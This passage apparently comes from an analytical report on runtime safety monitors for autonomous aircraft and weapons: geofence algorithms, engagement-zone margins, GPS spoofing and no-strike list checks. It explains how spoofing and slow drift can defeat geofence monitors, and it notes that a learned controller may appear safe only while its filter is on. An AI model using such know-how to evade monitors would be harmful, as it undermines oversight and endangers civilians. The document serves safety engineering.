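Cofer's taxiing demonstration is closer to what a weapon would need, because the supervised component was a neural network. His team built the system to ASTM F3269-17, an industry standard for bounding the behaviour of complex systems. They also checked a model of the architecture with a formal verification tool and wrote an assurance case, a structured argument that links each safety claim to its evidence. The monitor kept the aircraft on the pavement, but Cofer's conference summary does not report how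 many runs the team made, how often the aircraft halted unnecessarily, or how often it left the pavement without the monitor.

The US Air Force tests autonomy software in flight on the X-62A VISTA, a modified F-16 based at Edwards Air Force Base in California. Kerianne Hobbs of the Air Force Research Laboratory describes the safeguard in Castrejon's article. Engineers set limits tighter than the aircraft's true ones, such as a lower maximum speed, to make what she calls a sandbox. The experimental software may fly anywhere inside it, but if the aircraft leaves, control switches to a human, who recovers the aircraft.

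This arrangement lets engineers try learned controllers without proving anything about them, but it relies on a person as the fallback controller. The margin between the sandbox and the aircraft's true limits gives that person time to react. An uncrewed munition with no radio link would need software to do that job. Hobbs said in 2023 that she hoped to add geofencing and that combining several safety systems was one of the biggest challenges.

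#### A safety filter on the X-62A

Researchers have since flown a filter called Guardrails on the X-62A. It enforced g-limits, altitude floors and ceilings, and geofences, separately and in combination. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026) believe the flights, described in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, were the first use of control barrier functions on a full-scale fixed-wing aircraft.

Guardrails repeatedly simulates a backup manoeuvre, such as a return to level flight, from the aircraft's current state. It measures the smallest safety margin along the simulated path and checks whether the path ends in a small set of states known to be safe. The worse of the two results is the aircraft's margin. The filter then mixes the pilot's command with the backup command, using a weight λ that ranges from 0 (full pilot control) to 1 (full backup control).

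Blending two safe commands can produce an unsafe one. Guardrails can avoid this because the backup manoeuvre has full control at the edge of the safe set, where its path is known to stay inside the set. Mixing also avoids the optimisation problem that most such filters solve at every step.

Singletary and colleagues tested Guardrails in 14 scenarios over five flights. The aircraft stayed within its limits every time, including when the pilot deliberately tried to break them. This is much better evidence than a simulation, but the sample is small. A filter that failed one time in five would still pass all 14 trials about 4% of the time, if the trials were independent. Guardrails is also designed to supervise learned controllers, but the flights tested it only with a human pilot.

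### Announced programmes

The United States and Japan have a joint project called SAMURAI on runtime assurance for uncrewed aircraft. According to a short summary from the Royal Australian Air Force, the project's drones are meant to monitor their own performance, operate safely and work with next-generation fighters. The summary gives no test results.

The US Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft are uncrewed jets that will accompany crewed fighters. Test teams have reportedly swapped one autonomy package for another in flight. Runtime assurance should suit such swaps, since its proof can still hold when the advanced controller changes. But a successful swap shows only that the aircraft can run both packages. To show that a monitor could contain a faulty package, the testers would have to install one and observe the result.

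On 6 April 2026 one of the programme's prototypes, a YFQ-42A, crashed shortly after takeoff in California. The Air Force and the manufacturer, General Atomics, traced the crash to an autopilot that had miscalculated the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity. A monitor using the same wrong figures would have misjudged which states the aircraft could recover from.

### A pendulum and a rover

*The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of runtime assurance on two physical machines controlled by neural networks. On each machine, one computer ran both the network and the safety software. A hypervisor, a program that divides a computer into isolated virtual machines, separated the two so that a crash or cyberattack in one should not reach the other.

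The first machine was a motorised arm that had to balance a pole upright. The monitor calculated an index that was 0 at the balance point and 1 at the edge of an ellipse of recoverable states. When the index reached 1, the monitor switched control from the network to a simple, conventional controller, and it switched back only when the index had fallen to 0.1. In the reported run, someone pushed the pole and the network's response made the pole less stable. The monitor switched to the simple controller, which steadied the pole, and the network then took over again.

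The monitor checked only the pole's present state, although Nesti and colleagues note that a guarantee requires predicting the next one. They left out the prediction because computing time was short and their ellipse was conservative, and they never saw the omission cause a problem. The slowest exchange with the network took 3.98 of the 4 milliseconds available.

The second machine was a wheeled rover that drove itself down a 20-metre course with two turns. The monitor measured distances with a laser scanner and ignored the camera, whose images are harder to interpret reliably. As the rover neared an obstacle, the safety software capped its speed at 1.5 metres per second, then at 1, and finally stopped it until a human allowed it to continue. The team tried two kinds of trouble:

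- **A sudden obstacle.** Someone threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, and the monitor triggered a stop within a tenth of a second.
- **A simulated attack.** The team doubled the network's speed commands. The rover weaved, probably because the network had never driven that fast in training, but the monitor limited its speed near the walls and it finished the course without a stop.

The designers reduced the margins at the side walls because the corridor was only about two metres wide and cautious margins would have caused many needless stops. They argued that this was acceptable because the network's normal top speed was only one metre per second. A weapon's designer would face the same choice if the permitted area were narrow, but smaller margins would put people at risk.

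Nesti and colleagues present individual runs showing that a monitor can protect a real machine when its neural network fails. They do not compare failure rates with and without the monitor, so their results don't show how much safer it made the machine.

### Mission limits

Engineers have long found it harder to write limits for a mission than for a vehicle. In 2014 Barron Associates, a US engineering firm working for the Air Force Research Laboratory, presented a plan to monitor every level of an uncrewed aircraft's control. The plan specified what each part had to guarantee at the lower levels, such as stable flight or safe spacing, but listed the entry for mission planning as "TBD" (to be determined).

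*Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* reports an attempt to fill that gap in a driving simulator. The simulated car had to pass certain checkpoints, stay out of restricted regions and reach its goal on limited fuel. The researchers made its planner issue faulty commands, such as driving through a restricted region, and compared several monitors over 108 runs each.

| Monitor | Missions completed | Restricted-region violations | Fallbacks per run |
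|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 31% | 0 |
| Simplex, driving safety only | 44% | 31% | 1.4 |
| Collision avoidance only | 40% | 41% | 49.6 |
| Checks the mission's current state | 44% | 29% | 30.3 |
| Predicts the rest of the mission | 73% | 15% | 5.4 |

The Simplex monitor made no difference to mission success because nobody had given it the mission's rules, and a car can enter a forbidden street without hitting anything. Checking the mission's current state helped little, since the monitor often found violations too late to recover. The predictive monitor did much better, but the car still broke the restricted-region rule in 15% of runs, a rate that would be unacceptable for enforcing a no-strike list.

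Having the monitor look further ahead improved mission success but did not reduce these violations. When the monitor looked one step ahead, the car completed 52% of its missions and used the fallback almost 17 times per run. With four steps, it completed 72% and used the fallback about five times per run. The violation rate was 15% for every number of steps the researchers tried.

In all 30 failed missions, the fallback controller had already acted, usually by slowing the car and keeping it in lane, but this was not enough. Dense traffic was a factor in 21 of them. Better detection would not have saved most of these missions, because the monitor could detect that the mission was going wrong but had no better fallback to switch to.

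In runs without injected faults, the monitor also rejected 8% of acceptable commands with a four-step lookahead, 11% with six steps and 2% with eight. Mission success in these runs varied between 67% and 100% with no clear pattern. The success rates are all multiples of one-sixth, which suggests only about six runs per setting, too few to measure how much the false alarms reduced performance.

The planner in the main experiment followed written rules, but a smaller trial of 36 runs per method used a neural network instead. The network completed 28% of its missions alone, 25% with a driving-safety monitor and 75% with the mission monitor. Restricted-region violations fell from 22% with the driving-safety monitor to 17% with the mission monitor, a difference well within the margin of error. The trial therefore provides good evidence that the mission monitor helped a learned component finish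 its missions, but very little evidence that it kept the component out of restricted regions.

### Training with the safety filter on

Engineers can also use runtime assurance while a network is learning. Hobbs and colleagues note that researchers often call it a shield in this role. The shield prevents crashes during training, but if it corrects every dangerous command, the network may not learn what causes crashes and may keep issuing those commands.

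Hamilton, Dunlap and Hobbs studied whether agents trained this way come to depend on the filter. Engineers can check a network by running it with the filter on and then off. A dependent network would appear safe only with the filter on. The proof that the system stays within its limits would still hold while the filter worked, but the filter would have to intervene constantly, and any fault in it would leave the system under the control of a network that had not learned to act safely. Hobbs and colleagues intend runtime assurance to add to engineers' confidence in the advanced controller, and warn that engineers still need some confidence in that controller.

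### Flight safety and the use of force

Auto GCAS shows that a monitor can prevent real crashes over years of service when the limit is physical, the map is good and the fallback manoeuvre is well tested. The X-62A flights extend the evidence to altitude limits and geofences on a fast jet, but they covered only 14 scenarios, all with a human pilot. The physical tests of learned components are demonstrations, and the experiment with the clearest comparison was run in a simulator.

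None of these tests covers a decision to use force. The restricted regions in the driving experiment come closest, since the car could physically enter them but was forbidden to. But the monitor only had to track where the car was going, not identify objects or determine whether attacking them was lawful.

A useful test of attack decisions would present a weapon with many lawful and unlawful targets and measure how many unlawful attacks the monitor allowed and how many lawful ones it blocked. The testers would need to agree on whether attacking each target would be lawful, including targets whose status changes, such as a building that soldiers have just left. They would also need to score errors inside the engagement zone separately, because a monitor that only checks coordinates could stop every attack outside the zone and still let the weapon strike a civilian truck within it.

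## How is a geofence or engagement zone enforced?

Most geofences and engagement zones are polygons, which a planner defines by listing the coordinates of their corners. A floor and a ceiling altitude turn the polygon into a block of airspace. The monitor must check many times a second whether a point or a stretch of predicted path lies inside that block. NASA has published proofs and flight tests of software that does this for civilian drones.

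### Testing whether a point is inside

Software usually checks whether a point is inside a zone with one of two methods. One is ray casting, which extends an imaginary line from the point indefinitely in one direction, such as due north, and counts how many of the zone's edges it crosses. An odd number means the point is inside, because a line that starts inside must leave the zone once more than it enters.

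The other method computes the winding number, which is how many times the polygon's perimeter goes around the point. *Provably Correct Floating-Point Implementation of a Point-in-Polygon Algorithm*, by Moscato, Titolo and colleagues, describes a version that needs little arithmetic. The program divides the map into four quadrants centred on the point and notes which quadrant holds each corner of the polygon. It then follows the perimeter, adding 1 for each edge that passes anticlockwise into the next quadrant and subtracting 1 for each that passes clockwise. An edge that crosses to the opposite quadrant counts double. For a point in the middle of a square, each corner lies in a different quadrant and the total is 4. For a point east of the square, all the corners lie to the west, one edge adds 1, another subtracts 1, and the total of 0 means the point is outside.

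Both methods have awkward cases. If the northward line runs exactly through a corner, a program may count one crossing, two or none. Narkawicz and Hagen, in *Algorithms for Collision Detection Between a Point and a Moving Polygon*, avoid this by shifting any such corner slightly sideways before they count. The two methods can also disagree when a badly drawn polygon crosses itself. For example, the outline of a five-pointed star, drawn in one stroke, goes around its centre twice. Ray casting finds an even number of crossings and puts the centre outside, while the winding number puts it inside.

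Software should reject badly formed geofence polygons before launch. *The MINERVA Software Development Process* (Narkawicz, Muñoz and Dutle, 2018) describes checks that the corners are listed anticlockwise, that no two non-adjacent edges are too close together and that no corner is too sharp.

#### Rounding

Computers usually store coordinates to about 16 significant digits and round the result of each calculation. Moscato's team found a point less than a trillionth of a unit outside a polygon that the program places inside, because rounding changes the point's computed winding number from 0 to 4.

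An error that close to the edge has no practical importance, since no weapon can measure its position to a trillionth of a metre. Rounding is more worrying when it changes the count for an edge far from the point, which can happen if the point is almost level with one of the edge's corners. Researchers have conjectured that errors on different edges then cancel out, but Moscato and colleagues knew of no proof.

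They solved the problem by adding a third possible answer, a warning, which the program returns when rounding error could change the result of a comparison. They generated C code for this version and proved that whenever it returns one of the other two answers, exact arithmetic would give the same answer. For coordinates between −1,000 and 1,000, the allowance for rounding in a subtraction is under four trillionths of a unit, so warnings should be rare.

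The proof assumes that the exact algorithm correctly identifies the inside of a polygon. NASA had shown only that this algorithm agrees with another point-in-polygon algorithm, because a proof from first principles would require some difficult topology. *Polygon Processing for Safety-Critical Embedded Systems* describes a separate library from RPTU, a German university, that also uses three-valued logic and a theorem prover. The paper names degenerate cases, such as a point exactly on an edge, as a particular source of trouble.

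How a weapon's monitor should treat a point very near the edge of a zone depends on the zone. Narkawicz and Hagen count such a point as inside because they wanted aircraft to avoid storms. This is safe for an area the vehicle must stay out of, but in an engagement zone it would permit an attack just beyond the boundary. NASA's *PolyCARP*, an open-source package of polygon algorithms and their formal models, has separate tests for "definitely in" and "definitely out". The monitor should require "definitely in" for an engagement zone and "definitely out" for a protected area.

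#### Errors in translation

A program can have bugs even when its algorithm has been proved correct. NASA's programmers translated PolyCARP's algorithms by hand into ordinary programming languages. Narkawicz and colleagues compared the programs with the proved originals on 500 polygons, with 200 test points for each, and found four bugs. In one, a loop stopped before it reached the polygon's last edge. The program was supposed to suggest a nearby place for a straying vehicle to go, but it suggested one almost 700 metres away when the right answer was two metres away.

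After the repairs, the programs passed every test. The bugs were in software that checks polygons and directs a vehicle back to safety, and a fallback controller might rely on that software. Moscato's team later verified a C program that a tool generates from the proved algorithm, so no one has to translate the algorithm by hand.

### Checking a path

A monitor that tests the predicted position once a second can miss a violation between tests. At 60 metres per second, a weapon could cut across the corner of a forbidden area and leave before the next test. Narkawicz and Hagen instead treat the whole predicted path as a line and calculate whether it comes within a small distance of any edge.

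For a zone with a floor and a ceiling, their method first calculates when the vehicle will be between them, then checks its horizontal path for that period only. For a moving zone, it subtracts the zone's velocity from the vehicle's so that the zone can be treated as stationary. The method also handles zones whose corners move at different speeds. Such a zone changes shape as it travels, so a vehicle flying straight can cross the same edge twice.

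The proof that the main functions are correct assumes that the computer makes no rounding errors. The method also assumes that the vehicle flies straight during the prediction period, but a learned component can make it turn.

A straight line on a flat map is not quite the shortest path over the curved earth, which matters for long geofence edges. Neeley and Narkawicz (2017), in *Map Projection Induced Variations in Locations of Polygon Geofence Edges*, calculated the difference for the map projection that NASA's geofences use. If both ends of an edge are within 30 nautical miles of the map's centre, the two lines are at most 0.83 metres apart. Within 100 nautical miles, the proved limit is 30.5 metres, or 0.44 metres if each edge is shorter than 15 nautical miles.

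These limits are for a spherical earth. For the more accurate ellipsoid that satellite navigation uses, Neeley and Narkawicz have only numerical estimates. The error hardly matters for an engagement zone a few hundred metres wide, but it could matter for a long-range drone following a corridor beside a border. The planner can reduce the error by adding corners along the corridor's edges.

### The Safeguard device

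Many commercial drones run their geofence on the same computer as the autopilot, so one failure can disable both. NASA built a separate device, Safeguard, to avoid this. *SAFEGUARD* (Young, Dill and colleagues) describes it as a Simplex design with its own processor and positioning equipment. The device tests the boundaries with ray casting and winding numbers.

Before a flight, the operator loads Safeguard with one area the drone must stay in and any number of areas it must stay out of. Safeguard adds two lines on the safe side of each boundary. The terminate line is as far from the boundary as the drone could travel after its motors stop. The warning line is further back, at a multiple of that distance that the operator chooses. When the drone reaches the warning line, Safeguard signals the autopilot to turn away. If the drone still reaches the terminate line, a separate mechanism cuts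 the power, releases a parachute or forces a landing.

Both lines move during the flight because the distance depends on speed. Ignoring wind and air resistance, a drone that loses power at a height of 30 metres and a speed of 8 metres per second travels about 20 metres horizontally before it hits the ground. At 120 metres and 20 metres per second, it travels about 99 metres.

Young and colleagues flew a drone repeatedly across a boundary with Safeguard only recording, and found no false alarms or missed detections. In another test, an eight-rotor drone flew a route that led through a forbidden area above a road junction. It turned back at the warning line three times. When the team made the autopilot ignore the warnings, Safeguard triggered a landing before the drone reached the forbidden area. In a live NASA demonstration, Safeguard shut down a drone in flight, and the drone fell into a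 net.

*UAS Autonomous Hazard Mitigation through Assured Compliance with Conformance Criteria*, by Dill, Hayhurst and colleagues, reports that NASA proved many of Safeguard's smaller functions, such as the one that checks whether a ray crosses a given edge, but not the whole ray-casting method. The proofs also assume exact arithmetic. The team tested the actual code, again using 500 polygons with 200 points each, and checked that any point on which the code and the specification disagreed was very close to an edge. Dill and colleagues accept that complete assurance is out of reach.

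In 2017, Young's team had also not finished accounting for wind, which affects how far a falling drone drifts. The team was considering whether to assume stronger winds than forecast or to forbid takeoff above a certain wind speed. Ancel (2024) describes later NASA flights, which kept the safety software independent of the autopilot and added a continuous estimate of risk.

Safeguard's terminate line works because a small drone without power soon comes down. A fixed-wing weapon has to turn back, which takes room. Slagel and colleagues model an aircraft in a circular airspace, where an untrusted controller may fly it in the middle and a fallback controller turns it around once it enters an outer ring. An aircraft flying at 50 metres per second and banked at 45 degrees needs a circle about 510 metres across, so it could not loiter inside an engagement zone 500 metres wide even with perfect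 navigation.

### Where the weapon flies, aims and does damage

The area where a weapon may fly therefore usually has to be larger than the area where it may attack. The monitor also has to distinguish the aim point from the area the explosion affects, because a weapon aimed just inside the engagement zone can still send fragments into a house outside it.

Each limit needs different information:

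- **Flight.** Besides position and velocity, the monitor needs to know how much room the fallback manoeuvre takes.
- **Aim.** The monitor needs the coordinates of the proposed aim point. If the weapon works these out from its own position and the direction of its camera, any error in its position carries over to the target.
- **Effects.** The monitor needs to know how far the weapon may land from its aim point and how far the blast and fragments reach.

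A hypothetical engagement zone is 500 metres on each side, and its monitor allows 15 metres for position error, 50 for miss distance and 60 for the weapon's effects. To keep the effects inside the zone, the monitor must add these allowances and accept only aim points at least 125 metres from every edge. Those points form a square 250 metres on each side, a quarter of the zone's area.

| What must stay inside the zone | Margin from every edge | Area left |
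|---|---|---|
| The weapon in flight, before room to turn | 15 m | 88% |
| The point of impact | 65 m | 55% |
| The effects of the explosion | 125 m | 25% |

The display should show the smaller square as well as the 500-metre one, because an operator who sees only the larger square might assume that the weapon can attack anywhere in it. Even inside the smaller square, the monitor has checked only the location, and whether a particular object may be attacked is a separate legal question.

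Small zones lose the largest share of their area. With the same margins, a square one kilometre wide keeps 56% of its area, one 300 metres wide keeps about 3%, and one 250 metres wide keeps none. A strip 200 metres wide along a road has no permitted aim points, however long it is, and a zone with a narrow middle may split into two pieces. The software that shrinks the polygon must handle these cases correctly, and the monitor should recheck the new shape before using it.

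For a protected place inside the zone, the margin extends outward instead. To keep the weapon's effects off a hospital, the monitor must exclude every aim point within 125 metres of the building's outline.

#### Why the margins are only probable

Moscato's proof can guarantee that the computer compares two sets of coordinates correctly, but not that the weapon will land within 50 metres of its aim point. That figure comes from tests, and a few weapons will always miss by more than the tests indicate.

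The risk of crossing the zone's edge depends on how the 50 metres is defined. Militaries often describe accuracy by circular error probable, the radius within which half the weapons land. If the 50 metres is this radius, half the weapons miss by more. If the errors also follow a bell curve in each direction, and position error and weapon effects use up their full allowances, an attack aimed at the middle of one side of the inner square has about a 12% chance of sending its effects over the zone's edge. At a corner of the inner square, where the weapon can cross either of two edges, the chance is about 22%.

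If the designer wants 99.9% of weapons to land within 50 metres, the circular error probable has to be about 16 metres. The designer has to size the other two allowances the same way. If each of the three has at most a one in a thousand chance of being too small, the chance that the effects leave the zone is at most three in a thousand for each attack. This holds even if the errors are related, because the effects can cross the boundary only if at least one allowance is too small.

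These calculations assume that the weapon works normally. If a fin jams, the weapon may miss by hundreds of metres, and test data from working weapons will not predict the error. It is also hard to bound how far fragments travel, since a few may fly much farther than the rest. Designers can reduce the risk with larger margins, but they have to state how much risk remains.

### Time, altitude and zones that move

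An engagement zone usually expires, so the monitor must check when the weapon will hit as well as when it starts the attack. If the final run takes 20 seconds, the latest safe start is 20 seconds before the zone expires, or slightly earlier to allow for clock error. The clock also needs protection, because many systems get the time from the same satellites that give them their position.

An altitude limit depends on the point it is measured from. A floor of 300 metres above sea level is only 100 metres above the top of a 200-metre hill. A barometric altimeter infers height from air pressure, so a change of five hectopascals, which weather can cause in a few hours, shifts its reading by about 40 metres. A weapon must descend through its floor to attack, so the monitor has to lift that limit when it approves the attack and restore it if the weapon breaks off.

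Some zones have to move, such as an engagement zone around an enemy convoy or a protected area around friendly troops. Subtracting velocities simplifies the geometry, but the weapon still needs the zone's current position. Suppose a convoy was travelling at 10 metres per second and the weapon has received no update for 30 seconds. If the monitor has moved the zone forward at that speed but the convoy stopped just after the last update, the zone is 300 metres out of place. In the earlier example, this error would eliminate every permitted aim point. A moving engagement zone should therefore shrink between updates and expire if none arrives.

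### Brimstone's search area

Limits of this kind are older than the current generation of learned components. Brimstone, a British anti-armour missile, entered service with the Royal Air Force in 2005. Its original version used a millimetre-wave radar to find vehicles after launch without help from the aircraft's crew. According to public descriptions, the crew could program the missile to search only within a chosen area, for example to avoid nearby friendly forces, and it would destroy itself if it found no target there.

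Brimstone has a simple engagement zone, with self-destruction as the fallback. The zone limits where the missile looks for a target. A limit on where its effects fall would also have to allow for the missile's accuracy and the reach of its warhead. Public descriptions explain what the function does, but they do not establish how accurately the missile kept to its area or how often the self-destruct worked. Brimstone is therefore good evidence that militaries found such limits useful and practical to build, but weak evidence of how reliable they are.

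The search area also did not determine what the missile would hit inside it. In 2008, Britain added a laser seeker so that a person could mark the target, because the rules of engagement in Iraq and Afghanistan required closer human control over each strike.

### When the weapon does not know where it is

Every check so far relies on an accurate estimate of the weapon's position, which most drones get mainly from satellite signals. These signals are weak by the time they reach the ground, and an enemy can jam or spoof them. Jamming overwhelms the signals with noise, so the receiver can no longer calculate its position. Spoofing replaces them with imitations, so the receiver calculates a false position and may report it as accurate.

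Jamming is easier to handle than spoofing because the monitor can detect that the signal has gone. Spoofing can defeat a geofence without causing any fault in it. Suppose a weapon is 200 metres east of its engagement zone and false signals shift its calculated position 300 metres to the west. The polygon test correctly finds that the false position is inside the zone, so the monitor allows an attack outside the zone even if the test has been proved correct.

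Electronic warfare appears to have sent strike drones into countries that were not their targets. In August 2025 a drone crashed and exploded in a field in Tartu County, Estonia. Estonia's Internal Security Service said it may have been a Ukrainian drone heading for targets in Russia that was pushed off course by Russian satellite jamming and other interference. This explanation is plausible, but it is an official assessment, not a published technical investigation.

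The cause of a larger incident the next month is disputed. On 10 September 2025, about twenty Russian drones entered Poland. The head of Belarus's general staff said that electronic warfare had made drones lose their way, but the Polish government treated the incursion as deliberate. Outsiders could not easily tell from the flight paths whether a drone was lost or had been sent there. The same ambiguity would make it hard to investigate a geofenced weapon that struck outside its zone, unless the weapon had transmitted a record of its calculated position.

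#### Navigating without satellites

Safeguard's designers expected satellite navigation to fail at times and allowed for a second source of position. In tests they used Locata, a network of small radio transmitters on the ground, and flew close to buildings to degrade the satellite signal. Neither test resembles an enemy's attempt to deceive the receiver. An attacking force can also rarely install transmitters around its target in advance.

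Inertial navigation uses accelerometers and gyroscopes to measure the weapon's movements, then adds these up to estimate how far it has travelled since its last known position. It needs no outside signal, so an enemy cannot jam the sensors by radio, but small errors grow quickly. A constant accelerometer error of *b* produces a position error of ½*bt*² after *t* seconds. An error of 0.01 m/s², about a thousandth of the acceleration of gravity, puts the estimate out by 18 metres after one minute and 450 metres after five.

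Terrain navigation can correct this drift by comparing measured heights of the ground below the weapon, or pictures of that ground, with a stored map. This method works poorly over water or flat, featureless land, and pictures may no longer match the map after snow or heavy bombardment. If a neural network matches the pictures, that network's errors also affect the monitor.

The monitor can also use inertial navigation to detect spoofing, by rejecting any satellite fix that differs too much from the inertial estimate. This catches a sudden jump of 300 metres. A patient attacker can produce the same error in five minutes by moving the false position one metre per second. If the monitor resets its inertial estimate to each new satellite fix, it may never detect this drift. It should keep at least one inertial estimate that satellite data cannot correct, and compare that estimate with the satellite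 fixes over several minutes.

#### Shrinking the permitted area

A fixed margin for position error is safe only while the weapon's navigation stays as accurate as the designer assumed. When it gets worse, the monitor should move the permitted boundary inwards. In the 500-metre zone, suppose the weapon loses its last trusted fix and continues with the accelerometer error above. Adding the drift to the original 125-metre margin gives these results:

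| Time since last trusted fix | Added position error | Total margin | Area left for aim points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 0 m | 125 m | 25% |
| 60 s | 18 m | 143 m | 18% |
| 120 s | 72 m | 197 m | 4% |
| 158 s | 125 m | 250 m | None |

After just over two and a half minutes, the monitor must block every attack, even if the weapon is actually in the centre of the zone. A terrain fix accurate to 30 metres would restore the permitted area to about 19%. In the meantime, the safety zone around a protected building must grow by the same amounts.

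The calculation depends on an accurate estimate of the error. Real inertial systems also drift because of gyroscope faults, temperature and vibration, so the designer should use a tested upper limit on the whole system's drift. Spoofing is worse because the receiver may calculate a small uncertainty around a position that is entirely wrong. The margin has to start growing when the monitor can no longer rely on the signal, which may be well before it can confirm an attack.

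An enemy who knows the rule can stop the weapon from attacking by jamming it for long enough. Commanders may then press for a smaller margin or a longer time limit, particularly where jamming is constant. Either change would let the weapon attack more often but would also make it more likely to strike outside the zone.

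## How does a no-strike list become a machine check, and how can it fail?

The geometric check that keeps a weapon inside an engagement zone can also keep its effects off a hospital, as long as the monitor has the hospital's correct location. That location comes from a no-strike list, which analysts and staff officers compile before an attack, sometimes years before.

### How armed forces compile the list

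The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015), an instruction to US military commands, explains in detail how a no-strike list is put together, though newer editions have replaced it. The Pentagon approved a new edition of its targeting doctrine, *Joint Targeting*, in April 2026 but did not release it, according to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, so the 2018 edition is the latest available to the public. Both the 2015 instruction and the 2018 doctrine keep protected places on one list and military targets on others.

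Each regional command, such as Central Command for the Middle East, keeps the no-strike list for its area. Its staff start by searching the military's main target database, where every facility has a five-digit code for its function. Hospitals are coded 43410, mosques 77612 and ordinary schools 49610. The search collects every record with a protected code, so it misses a school miscoded as a barracks, even if the coordinates are accurate. Staff then add places reported by diplomats, allies, aid groups and others, sometimes by phone or fax.

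An entry must include at least the country, an identification number, the record's status, the function code, the name, the coordinates and the method used to obtain them. Under the instruction, it should also include the building's outline. Anyone who nominates a new site should include the number of people there and their working hours, if known.

The instruction sorts protected facilities by sensitivity. Category I includes embassies, hospitals, schools, places of worship, refugee camps and dams. Category II includes private homes, markets, stadiums, power stations and food stores.

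Adding a place to the list is easier than removing one. A command may add an unverified site if it is at risk. Only the regional commander or a designated representative may change an entry's status, unless a higher authority decides otherwise. The command must record the time and reason for the change. When a place loses its protection, analysts add a second, "hostile" code to its record and keep the civilian code, so software has to read both. Troops may attack without waiting for this paperwork if they are taking fire from the place, or if intelligence confirms its military use and the strike is urgent.

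A restricted target is a valid military target that forces may attack only in certain ways. For example, commanders might forbid the destruction of a headquarters because analysts are still learning from its radio traffic. Its list entry gives the restriction, the reason for it and the person who can approve an attack. For a restricted target, a monitor would compare the proposed weapon and method with the restriction, or check for a signed approval. For a protected place, it would block any attack. The instruction requires separate lists, and software that merged them might treat a hospital as a target that an officer can approve.

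Armed forces designed these procedures to inform a commander's decision. Under the US instruction, a protected building beside a lawful target does not rule out an attack, and staff should not use a damage estimate as their only reason to delay one. The French forces' doctrine centre also describes its estimation method as a decision aid, not a restrictive framework (CICDE, 2014). A monitor that rejects every overlap is therefore stricter than the human procedure that supplies its data.

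### The check, step by step

On a weapon, the check could work like this:

1. **Load the list.** Before launch, the monitor verifies the file's digital signature, a code that only the issuing command can produce and that stops matching if anyone alters the file.
2. **Check its date and coverage.** The monitor rejects a list that has expired or that leaves out part of the area the weapon can reach. Last month's list still has a valid signature, so the signature alone would not reveal that a crew had loaded the wrong one.
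3. **Draw the footprints.** The monitor takes the outline of each protected place and extends it by a margin for mapping error.
4. **Predict the effects.** Around the proposed aim point, the monitor draws the area that the blast and fragments could reach, with allowances for position error and for the weapon's accuracy.
5. **Compare.** If that area touches any footprint, the monitor refuses the attack. It also refuses if the list is missing or damaged, or if the calculation does not finish in time.
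6. **Repeat the comparison before arming,** because the aim point may have moved.

Refusing when the list is missing is essential. Software that compares a target with an empty list finds no overlap and approves everything.

The monitor also needs each building's outline, because it should measure the 125-metre margin from the earlier example outward from the walls. Suppose a hospital building measures 80 by 60 metres and its entry contains only the centre point. If the monitor measures from that point, it will accept an aim point 130 metres away, which can be just 80 metres from a corner of the building. The Joint Chiefs of Staff call outlines essential to estimating damage, and they warn that coordinates from coarser satellite images are not accurate enough for automated tools.

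Allowing for footprints quickly reduces the space for aim points. In the earlier 500-metre zone, a very small clinic at the centre, with another 10 metres for mapping error, would rule out about 87% of the 250-metre square left for aim points. If the monitor treated every private home and market the same way, it would block nearly all attacks in a town. Someone therefore has to decide which entries are hard constraints and which a person will weigh before launch.

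### What a proof covers and what the data must supply

Engineers can prove the comparison is correct, using methods like those Moscato's team applied to polygons. The theorem would be that whenever the monitor approves an attack, the predicted effects stay clear of every footprint on the list. It would not cover a protected place that is missing from the list.

| What engineers can prove about the software | What people must establish about the data |
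|---|---|
| It accepts only a list with the command's signature | Whether the command's records were right |
| It rejects a list past its expiry date | When anyone last checked each entry |
| It compares the attack with every entry | Whether every protected place has an entry |
| It detects every overlap with a listed outline | Whether the outlines match the buildings |

A newly signed no-strike list can contain a record that nobody has checked for ten years. The US instruction says the imagery behind a damage estimate should be no more than 90 days old, or 180 with a waiver, but a footnote explains that this does not set a schedule for refreshing the database. A machine check therefore needs a last-verified date for each entry as well as for the file.

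Auditors can estimate how much is missing from a no-strike list, though nobody can prove that the list is complete. They could choose 300 clinics at random from a health ministry register that the list's compilers had not used, then check whether each one is on the list. If all 300 were, the auditors could be 95% confident that the list omitted no more than about 1% of the clinics in the register. If the register contained 1,000 clinics, up to ten might still be missing from the list. The audit would also miss any clinic absent from both records, such as a field clinic in a basement.

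### Ambulances, displaced people and unlisted sites

An embassy or a hospital usually keeps its location and function for years, but an ambulance travelling at 15 metres per second covers 900 metres in a minute. Two minutes after its last report, it could be anywhere in a circle of about ten square kilometres. Unless the monitor forbids attacks throughout that circle, it could permit one at the ambulance's location.

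A no-strike list can also miss displaced people. When families shelter in an empty factory, its coordinates and function code stay the same. An organised refugee camp can have an entry, but a group that stops beside a road for one night will not. A clinic that opened last week may be missing because nobody has told the military about it.

The US procedure leaves these cases to people. Analysts must account for any tents they see near a target, and the instruction encourages them to study how people use a site over time. A weapon without an operator would have to recognise the tents or the ambulance with its own sensors, because their position no longer settles whether it may attack them. Runtime assurance was supposed to avoid relying on such recognition, since nobody can prove that a neural network will recognise these objects.

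Designers can limit the harm from recognition errors by letting a recogniser refuse attacks but never approve them. The monitor cancels the attack if the recogniser detects a red cross or a crowd, and all the other checks still apply if it detects nothing. If the recogniser misses an ambulance, the weapon is therefore no more dangerous than it would be without a recogniser. This veto is worth having, but it reduces risk without creating a hard constraint. Commanders may also rely on it and become less careful about where they send the weapon.

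### Belgrade, 1999: the embassy had moved

In the three strikes below, people chose the targets. On 7 May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, an American bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. That July, CIA director George Tenet told a House committee that his agency had meant to destroy the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms procurement agency a few hundred metres away. An officer had worked out the building's position from its street address and the numbering on nearby streets, a technique too imprecise for aiming bombs.

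Reviewers then had a chance to notice that the coordinates belonged to an embassy. But the military and intelligence databases still placed the embassy at the address it had left in 1996, in another part of the city. One intelligence officer doubted that it was the right building and told colleagues so, but the strike went ahead. China's government rejected the American explanation.

A machine that compared the aim point with this list would have approved the attack even if its signature check and geometry were perfect, because the embassy's listed location was far from the aim point. An age limit on entries might have flagged the embassy's record as old, but it could not have shown where the embassy had moved. The software would have had to block attacks across much of the city until someone found the new location.

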